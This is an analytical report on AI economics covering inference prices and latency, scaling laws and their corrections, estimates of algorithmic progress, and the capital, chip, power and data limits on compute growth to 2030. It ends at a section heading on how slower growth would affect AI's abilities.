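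Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing power would raise prices for customers who need the best models, while everyday users would move to smaller ones.

Spending by heavy users has grown much faster than list prices. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), that figure was about $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, daily use rose from $11,000 to $23,000 in one month. At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI in a year of 250 working days.

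These figures measure spending, not price. Researchers may have run more agents, moved to more expensive models or given the agents longer tasks. OpenAI also pays only for the computing power its models use, not list prices, so its true cost is probably lower.

The journalist Ed Zitron conceded that old AI models may have become cheaper but objected that new ones cost about the same. The developer David Crespo replied by comparing AI to televisions. He argued that a television of a given quality has become far cheaper, and that nobody thinks televisions have become more expensive just because households have probably spent more on them in total. The two agree on the facts, and the token prices in the table fit Zitron's description fairly well.

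OpenAI's cost of revenue, which probably consists largely of inference (running its models for users), rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, as Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Revenue rose faster, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, so the cost per dollar of revenue fell from 72 cents to 57. OpenAI still made a large loss, but it spent more than twice as much on research and development as on cost of revenue.

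### How long does an answer take?

Developers often advertise speed in tokens per second, but a user has to wait for the finished answer. Leaving out the time an agent spends using tools, the wait is

time to first token + number of tokens / tokens per second

Suppose an old model generates 50 tokens a second and answers a question in 500 tokens, which takes 10 seconds. A new model generates tokens three times as fast, at 150 a second, but it produces 15,000 reasoning tokens before answering. Its answer takes about 100 seconds, roughly ten times as long.

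Newer models can produce answers of the same quality sooner because they need fewer tokens. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath example, token use fell by a factor of 8.6 in eight months. The wait would have fallen by the same factor if both models had generated tokens at the same speed, although a larger model may be slower.

Speed and price also depend on each other. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, which can take longer than the arithmetic. The operator can save money by having the chip read them once and calculate the next token for many customers at the same time. Serving more customers at once lowers the cost per token but makes each customer's answer slower, so a company can sell the same model as a cheap, slow service or an expensive, fast one.

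A price chart that ignores speed can therefore make slower service look like progress. Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest provider of each model partly to reduce this problem. In the comments on the LessWrong forum post *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference?*, its author agreed that many providers probably still set their prices for fast responses and said that better data would help.

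Hardware has improved in ways that could make answers faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity includes memory and communication between chips, which often limit how fast a model can generate text. But companies can use the extra capacity to serve more customers instead of answering each one sooner.

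An agent that takes two hours to complete a task keeps its user waiting much longer than a chatbot would, but it is still four times as fast as a person who would need eight hours. Whether frontier AI has become "faster" therefore depends on whether the user compares it with last year's model or with a person.

### Do high running costs fade?

Ord argues that the shift to reasoning models has made AI progress lastingly more expensive. In his view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so customers have to pay for those outputs to get the benefit.

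He supports this with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning therefore added about half as many points, so matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 100², or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning. If this pattern holds, developers will rely increasingly on inference, which they have to pay for at every use.

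Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the cost of a task may be high when an AI agent first succeeds at it, but soon falls. Epoch AI puts the fall at five- to tenfold a year. If the first success costs $50,000, a tenfold yearly fall would reduce the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. A fivefold yearly fall would reduce it to $10,000 and then $2,000. Ord's cost figures couldn't show this decline because they covered only models that were the best available when they came out.

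Prices fall partly because developers use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the answers of a large one. Epoch AI acknowledges that models below a certain size may never make good agents. It also acknowledges that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in unfamiliar situations, so the price of reaching a given benchmark score may fall faster than the price of the same ability in practice.

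Epoch AI was also sceptical of the factor of 10,000, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, the charts had few data points, and better training methods can make reinforcement learning more productive. In one study, an improved method gained more than twice as much from extra training as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training.

Both sides can be right about costs, because Ord is describing the frontier and Epoch AI is describing what happens to an ability afterwards. A simple model combines the two. Suppose that the cost of a frontier task rises by a factor of a each year, and that once an ability exists, its cost falls by a factor of b each year. In year t, an ability that first appeared in year s costs

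a^s × b^(−(t − s))

relative to a frontier task in year 0. A customer with a fixed budget can afford abilities up to the point where this cost equals the budget. Solving for s shows that the customer's position advances at a fraction

ln b / (ln a + ln b)

of the frontier's speed. With Gundlach and colleagues' ranges of 3 to 18 for a and 5 to 10 for b, the fraction is between 36% and 68%. If the frontier time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon this customer can afford doubles every 6 to 11 months. Rising costs slow progress for this customer but don't stop it.

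Gundlach and colleagues found something similar. Among models with the same running cost, scores on the science benchmark improved about half as fast as when costs could rise. Rising costs explained much less of the progress on mathematics and software repair.

The higher cost of frontier models could come from using more tokens on the same task or from taking on larger tasks, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out. Larger tasks are less of a problem because they would also cost more if a person did them.

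In a related post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that successful runs by frontier models cost about 3% as much as human labour on tasks at the models' 50% time horizon, where half the attempts fail. This share hasn't risen as the models have improved. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success would be about 6% of the human cost, and someone also has to check the work. Even so, costs could rise a lot before they became the obstacle to using AI.

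Redwood Research's figure differs from Ord's $120 an hour for GPT-5 because they measured different costs. Redwood Research averaged the cost of successful runs. Ord looked at how the cost rises as a model approaches the longest tasks it can do, where much more spending brings little extra success. A user who stops an agent when it makes little progress will face costs closer to Redwood Research's figure.

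### Comparison with computers and other technologies

The best computers have also become more expensive. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of 1976, cost about $8 million and could do up to 160 million calculations a second. El Capitan, the fastest of 2024, cost about $600 million and reached 1.7 billion billion calculations a second. After adjusting for inflation, El Capitan cost about 14 times as much as the Cray-1, and it is about 10 billion times as fast. Phones now easily outperform the Cray-1 too.

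A technology can therefore get exponentially cheaper while its frontier costs rise, but those costs have risen much faster in AI than in computers. The price of the top computer grew between 5% and 6% a year after inflation, while the cost of running benchmarks on the best AI models at least tripled each year. Calculations also became vastly cheaper on the best computers, whereas the cost of the best AI models relative to the human work they do has stayed about the same, by Redwood Research's measure.

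Statisticians have had similar trouble measuring the prices of microprocessors and AI models. Zhu cites a study which found that an official US index understated the fall in microprocessor prices after chip makers stopped cutting the prices of existing chips. Buyers got more for their money from new chips, as they now do from new AI models, but an index that tracks existing products captures little of this improvement.

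Investors have claimed that AI is getting cheaper faster than earlier technologies did. A slide by the investment firm BOND compares AI with electricity and other technologies from "Year 0", but according to its small print, this is the first year with data, not necessarily the year the technology was introduced. It also measures the cost of a fixed number of tokens (about 75 words of text), regardless of their quality.

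The claim is better supported than the slide. A 5- to 10-fold yearly fall is a price drop of 80–90% a year, compared with 57% for DNA sequencing and 39% for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data. But the AI estimates cover only two to four years, while the transistor record covers 38.

Faster price declines are also harder to predict. If AI followed the pattern in Farmer and Lafond's data, a fivefold yearly fall would come with a typical yearly shock of about 1.2 in natural log units. A forecast one year ahead, based on three yearly changes, would have a typical error of a factor of four, compared with a factor of 1.2 for solar modules. None of the technologies in the data improved as fast as AI, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that prices could barely move next year even if the forecast is a fivefold fall.

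## How much more computing does each gain in ability take?

Developers have had to multiply their training compute for each further gain in ability. Over the last decade, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Better methods and data have cut the compute needed for a given result, probably by a factor of at least two or three a year.

### The first scaling laws

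A language model's prediction error, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a straight line when both axes were logarithmic. For a developer who uses compute as efficiently as possible, they estimated

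loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. This is a power law, like Wright's law, but with a very small exponent. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or about a million times as much compute.

The line can't continue to zero, because even a perfect model couldn't know how a writer will finish a sentence. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added a floor:

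loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible error, which comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. A larger model reduces A / N^α, and more text reduces B / D^β. The estimates, based on more than 400 models, are 1.69 for E, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, over 7 points more than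 Gopher.

### What does it take to halve the error?

If a developer balances model size and text in the best way, both reducible terms shrink at the same rate. The reducible error, which is the part of the loss above E, is then proportional to

C^(−αβ/(α + β))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' published values, reducible error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154. Ten times the compute therefore leaves 70% of the reducible error. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)), and halving it again takes about 8,000 times the original amount.

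If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes 2.8 years to grow 90-fold, which is enough to halve the reducible error. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the error halves every 1.7 years. The error falls exponentially only because the inputs grow exponentially. If a developer instead added the same amount of compute each year, each halving would take 90 times as long as the one before.

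Fivefold growth is slightly faster than the long-run average. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of the largest training runs at about fourfold a year, with spending growing about 2.5-fold and compute per dollar about 1.5-fold. By the formula above, GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train in 2020. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in 2025. Sam Altman said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

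Better chips offset only part of the cost. If compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the 90-fold increase in the example costs about 29 times as much. With algorithmic efficiency tripling, halving the reducible error costs about 7 times as much.

### Corrections to the formula

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper had rounded β from 0.285 to 0.28, which noticeably worsened the fit. The original confidence intervals were also far too narrow. Intervals that tight would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues probably did fewer than 500.

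The corrected exponents are 0.348 for model size and 0.366 for text, which means that added compute improves models somewhat more than the original fit implied. They also support the practical advice better. The published formula implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

Other experiments give much smaller exponents. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a compute exponent of 0.093 on small models, using different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. The table shows the effect of this difference in exponents.

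| Source of the exponent | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the reducible error | Years at 5-fold growth | Years at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | 90 times | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 49 times | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 0.093 | 1,700 times | 4.6 | 2.8 |

The amount of error left to remove is also uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues put the floor at 1.82 instead of 1.69. Their corrected formula leaves only 0.16 of Chinchilla's loss reducible, compared with about 0.25 under the published one. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to reproduce their results. The power-law shape is therefore much better established than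 any particular exponent.

### From prediction error to ability

Loss is an imperfect measure of ability. It is an average over all tokens, many of which are easy to predict, such as the end of a common phrase. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a model predicts the few tokens on which a proof or a program depends. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at mathematics without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

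*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates ability to compute directly, using the scale that Epoch AI later converted into ECI points. It compares models within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation share the same data and methods. Ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

The average value of k is 0.168, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 units, about 70% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On this scale, exponential growth in compute produces only linear growth in ability.

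The paper also finds that METR's time horizon, in minutes, is roughly e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58). Putting the two formulas together makes the horizon proportional to

compute^(3.69 × 0.168) = compute^0.62

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the horizon by about 4, and doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute. For the same model, the gain from added compute looks poor when measured in units of ability but fairly good when measured in hours of work. These figures are approximate because k ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations, so the factor of 4 could be anywhere from 2.8 to 5.5. None of the Llama models used for the estimate was a reasoning model.

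### How fast do training methods improve?

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed result falls. Their estimates usually include the effect of better data as well as better algorithms.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did.

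*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gets a higher figure by using ability instead of prediction error. Excluding the effect of compute, the ability of frontier models rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing by k converts this into a compute factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 a year. Because k is in the exponent, small errors in k change the factor a lot. The three Llama generations give factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50.

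*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on LessWrong, measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. For each of several benchmark scores, it tracks the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score between 2023 and 2025. This minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two models.

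| Estimate | Period | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Compute needed for a given prediction performance | 2.8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Up to 2025 | Compute needed for a given ability, among frontier models | 6 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 2023–2025 | Least compute used by any model to match a benchmark score | 16 to 60 |

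Catching up is easier than going first, because a later developer can use distillation and already knows that the goal is achievable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. The first model to reach a score may also have used more compute than it needed. A commenter on the LessWrong post suspected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model had inflated the result. Leaving both out lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44 but didn't change the median.

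Later models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need more inference compute to get their scores, which training compute doesn't include. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The factor of 3 suits the worked example better than the 60-fold figure because it is based on prediction performance rather than benchmark scores.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three similar estimates of progress, a factor of 3 to 4 a year. One is from Ho and colleagues, and another is a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third is the threefold yearly improvement in *The Price of Progress*. That figure is for the cost of running models, so it may match the others only by coincidence.

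The Epoch AI post estimates progress at about 10-fold a year once reinforcement learning and other later training are included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The statistics can't easily separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, so the estimate will be wrong if the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, or the worst. The author says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of his own papers found.

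### Do better methods depend on larger models?

The usual estimates assume that a better method saves the same share of compute at every scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold increase in training efficiency over an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, but together the improvements produced a 7.9-fold increase.

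They found much larger gains from the transformer, the network design that replaced the LSTM after 2017 and underlies most current language models. Its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

This can make progress appear where nobody has invented anything. Suppose that the reducible error falls as C^(−p) with an old method and as C^(−q) with a new one, where q is larger. To match the new method at compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so the measured gain is proportional to

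C^(q/p − 1)

If q is 35% larger than p and compute grows fourfold a year, the measured gain grows by 62% a year, even if developers keep using the same method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that one modern design's gain over the LSTM grows at a similar rate, 63% a year. The same design's gain over an ordinary transformer does not grow.

Extending their results to 2023 levels of compute, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and the amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found. For small models, total progress over about a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

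The experiments used fewer than 10^18 operations, but the conclusions concern models trained with about 10^22 or more. Epoch AI considers this extrapolation risky and points out that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data. The study didn't test data or reinforcement learning. But if even part of the result holds, the tripling of efficiency in the worked example depends partly on the fivefold growth in compute, so a developer who stopped building larger models would also gain less from better methods.

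### Reinforcement learning and longer inference

Developers can also spend compute after a model has learned to predict text, a stage called pre-training. They can use it for reinforcement learning or for longer inference, and in both cases progress on harder problems takes multiplied amounts. If a model solves a problem with probability p at each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

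1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, a hundred attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success. If its chance on each attempt is 0.01%, it needs 10,000 attempts to have the same 63% chance. A success gives the training program something to reinforce during reinforcement learning, or gives the user an answer during inference if someone can tell which attempt is right. OpenAI's charts for o1 fit this pattern.

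In early 2026, some forecasters argued that part of the recent speed-up would end once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training compute. In the table's invented example, total training compute grows fourfold a year.

| Year | Total compute | Share for reinforcement learning | Compute for reinforcement learning | Growth from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | – |
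| 1 | 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 40-fold |
| 2 | 16 | 50% | 8 | 20-fold |
| 3 | 64 | 60% | 38 | 4.8-fold |
| 4 | 256 | 60% | 154 | 4-fold |

If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the gain from reinforcement learning in year 4 is less than 40% of the gain in year 1. Progress in this example slows even though total compute keeps growing as fast as before.

At least one company seems to have reached the later rows. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training. Yet overall progress doesn't seem to have slowed. The ECI has risen steadily since late 2024, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025. Other companies may have had more room to scale up reinforcement learning, or developers may have found better training methods and problems. The argument could therefore hold for reinforcement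 learning but not for overall progress.

A slowdown wouldn't undo the earlier gains. After two years, time horizons that double every three and a half months are about 11 times as long as they would be if they doubled every seven months.

### A departure from "cheaper", or the usual pattern?

Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities. If linear gains in ability require exponential growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), AI progress will be slow. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, it will grow exponentially. They don't think anyone can settle the question yet, and part of the disagreement is about units. The Llama results support the first possibility when ability is measured in index points and come closer to the second when it is measured in hours of work.

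Rising training budgets are one reason to think AI departs from the usual pattern. Solar panels became cheaper as the industry grew, while each new frontier model tends to cost more to train than the last. If spending stopped growing, better chips and a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 each year. The reducible error in the worked example would then halve every 3.0 years instead of every 1.7, or more slowly if better methods depend on scale.

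But inputs also grew in other technologies that progressed steadily. Chip makers' research effort doubled about every ten years while transistor density doubled about every two, so each doubling of effort came with five doublings of density. Spending on the largest AI training runs doubles about every nine months and the time horizon about every four months, so each doubling of spending comes with 2.3 doublings of the horizon. This comparison is rough because it leaves out chip factories and AI researchers, and a doubling of density isn't equivalent to a doubling of the time horizon. Still, it shows that AI's inputs have grown far faster than those behind Moore's law.

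The cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly over the same period. At a combined improvement of 4.5-fold a year, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million three years later. If spending on the leading model kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about $1.6 billion by then.

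## How long can spending and computing power keep growing?

Developers can probably keep increasing training compute at close to the recent rate, about fivefold a year, until 2028 or so. By 2030 that rate would require a single data centre costing several trillion dollars, so growth will probably have slowed by then. Slower growth in compute would slow AI progress, but there is little reason to think progress would stop.

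### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets such as chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the first four companies' capex was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table shows their yearly totals, with the 2025 figure from Tom's Hardware and the others from Fitzgerald.

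| Year | Capex of the four companies | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | – |
| 2025 | $410 billion | 64% |
| 2026 (planned) | $720–740 billion | about 78% |
| 2027 (Fitzgerald's forecast) | about $1,000 billion | about 37% |

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre builders will spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Even that would be an increase of about 59%, so spending could pass a trillion dollars while its percentage growth slows.

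The companies can no longer pay for all this spending with cash from their own businesses. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that capex at the five was growing about 70% a year while cash from their operations grew 23%, and that Epoch AI predicted capex would overtake that cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more on capex than they generated in cash from operations.

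Investors are supplying more of the money, and some are getting nervous. The five companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Meta is considering a $95 billion share sale. On 29 October, after the latest results, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). None of them had cut its plans for lack of money. Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion, but only because suppliers delivered capacity late.

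AI revenue is growing faster than capex but is still much smaller. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Their combined revenue is about a tenth of the four companies' planned capex for the year.

The comparison is too harsh, because the equipment lasts for years. Alphabet spends about 65% of its technical capex on servers and networking, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest on data centres, which last 7 to 40 years. If all four companies spent in the same proportions and buildings lasted 20 years, capex of $730 billion would cost about $92 billion a year, before electricity, staff and interest. The companies also earn money from AI through cloud services and advertising. But each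 further year of capex adds a similar or larger annual cost, so revenue has to keep growing quickly for years.

Anthropic's computing costs fell as a share of revenue, from 201% in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). It has also signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, although some are conditional.

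Anthropic doesn't need to have the money in advance. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part that Broadcom backs pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the part it doesn't back. Investors lent another $15.2 billion for five data centres, with partial guarantees from Google.

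Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That seems right as long as revenue keeps rising. But Broadcom and Google profit from the same boom, so a fall in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and its guarantors at the same time.

### Chips and memory

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant.

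Leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and keep up these rates. After t years their share is

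20% × (4/3)^t

This is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Once they use nearly all the chips, they can't grow faster than chip production.

Computing power is already in short supply. The price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record capital spending wasn't enough to meet demand for computing power.

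Part of the shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips placed next to the processor to feed it data. It accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that memory shortages were limiting how quickly AI could scale (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). Memory has also improved more slowly than processors. In recent years the processing power of Nvidia's chips grew about eightfold, while their memory bandwidth grew about fourfold, according to Suleyman (2026), *The Exponential Compute Ramp*.

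New chip designs can still bring sudden gains. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the chips' combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

### Electricity and construction time

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so its owner can afford expensive electricity, but getting enough of it to one place is harder.

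Developers therefore look for sites that already have power. Anthropic's five data centres belong to different projects, and Epoch AI lists large grid connections and permits among the scarce resources their builders contributed. Using several builders lets Anthropic add capacity at several sites at once instead of waiting for one company to connect them all.

The largest training runs in 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to *Power demands of frontier AI training*, Epoch AI's summary of its study with the power-industry institute EPRI. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has about 1.1 gigawatts.

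Larger sites also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites a campus in Abilene, Texas, that was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began. Meta's larger Hyperion site will take four to five years. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. A company that wants ten times as much compute must therefore commit the money long before it knows what the resulting models can do.

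Longer construction times haven't slowed growth yet. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. But because construction takes so long, a loss of investor confidence now wouldn't slow growth immediately. Data centres already under construction would keep adding computing power for a year or two.

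### Training data

Developers need more data as well as more chips. At 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would use about 800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated that developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, including images, audio and video. There may therefore be enough data for such a run, but the low estimate is only half of what it would need.

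Vladimir Nesov is more pessimistic in *Slowdown After 2028*. He expected natural text to run out at about the time growth in compute slows, between 2027 and 2029. Reinforcement learning needs less human text, but Nesov suspected it mostly brought out abilities the model already had. The rapid rise in time horizons since reasoning models appeared is some evidence against that suspicion, at least for tasks a program can grade.

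### Epoch AI's projections to 2030

The 2024 study examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year. It estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would allow in 2030.

| Limit | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, using sites across the United States | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^31 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
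| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 |

Latency, the time that signals take to pass through the model and between chips, sets a minimum training time that adding chips can't reduce, because training consists of many steps in sequence. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used, would probably be feasible.

The study assessed what was technically possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. A later Epoch AI report, *AI in 2030*, also expected the trends in investment, chips, data and energy to continue. It named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown. By May 2026 Epoch AI was more cautious, writing that growth in compute was "not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon", because capital spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

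The inputs have stayed close to the 2024 projection so far. Training runs would have to grow 3.3-fold a year to get from Grok 4, the largest known run, to 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. Computing power at the largest sites has recently grown at that same rate. It's harder to tell whether training runs have kept pace, because leading companies have disclosed little about them since early 2025.

### What would fivefold growth cost?

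The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the site trained one model for 100 days at 40% of its maximum speed, it would perform about 2.4 × 10^27 operations, five times as many as were used to train Grok 4. The site is therefore a suitable starting point for projecting fivefold growth from 2026.

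According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar has historically risen about 30% a year, and it has risen 49% a year since 2023. If compute grows fivefold each year, its cost therefore multiplies by about 3.8 a year at the historical rate (5/1.3) or 3.4 at the recent one (5/1.49).

| Year | Training run (FLOP) | Cost of the site, chips improve 30% a year | Cost of the site, chips improve 49% a year |
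|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.4 × 10^27 | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10^28 | $135 billion | $117 billion |
| 2028 | 6 × 10^28 | $520 billion | $390 billion |
| 2029 | 3 × 10^29 | $2.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 2030 | 1.5 × 10^30 | $7.7 trillion | $4.4 trillion |

The 2028 site would cost more than half of the four companies' total planned spending for 2026. The 2030 site would cost at least 4% of the world's current yearly output. Somebody would have to build the whole site first, but a developer could reuse it, so 100 days out of a six-year life would account for only about 5% of the cost, or $200–350 billion.

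Electricity would be an even bigger obstacle. OpenAI's power capacity has tripled each year while its computing power has quadrupled, so it gets about a third more compute per gigawatt each year. At that rate, the 2030 site would need roughly 220 gigawatts, far above the 4 to 16 gigawatts that Epoch AI and EPRI expect. With 16 gigawatts, a developer could perform about 1.1 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. Reaching 2 × 10^29 would take about six months.

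Developers can ease these limits by training for longer, linking several data centers or calculating with less precise numbers, but none of these methods can multiply compute fivefold every year.

### How would slower growth affect AI's abilities?

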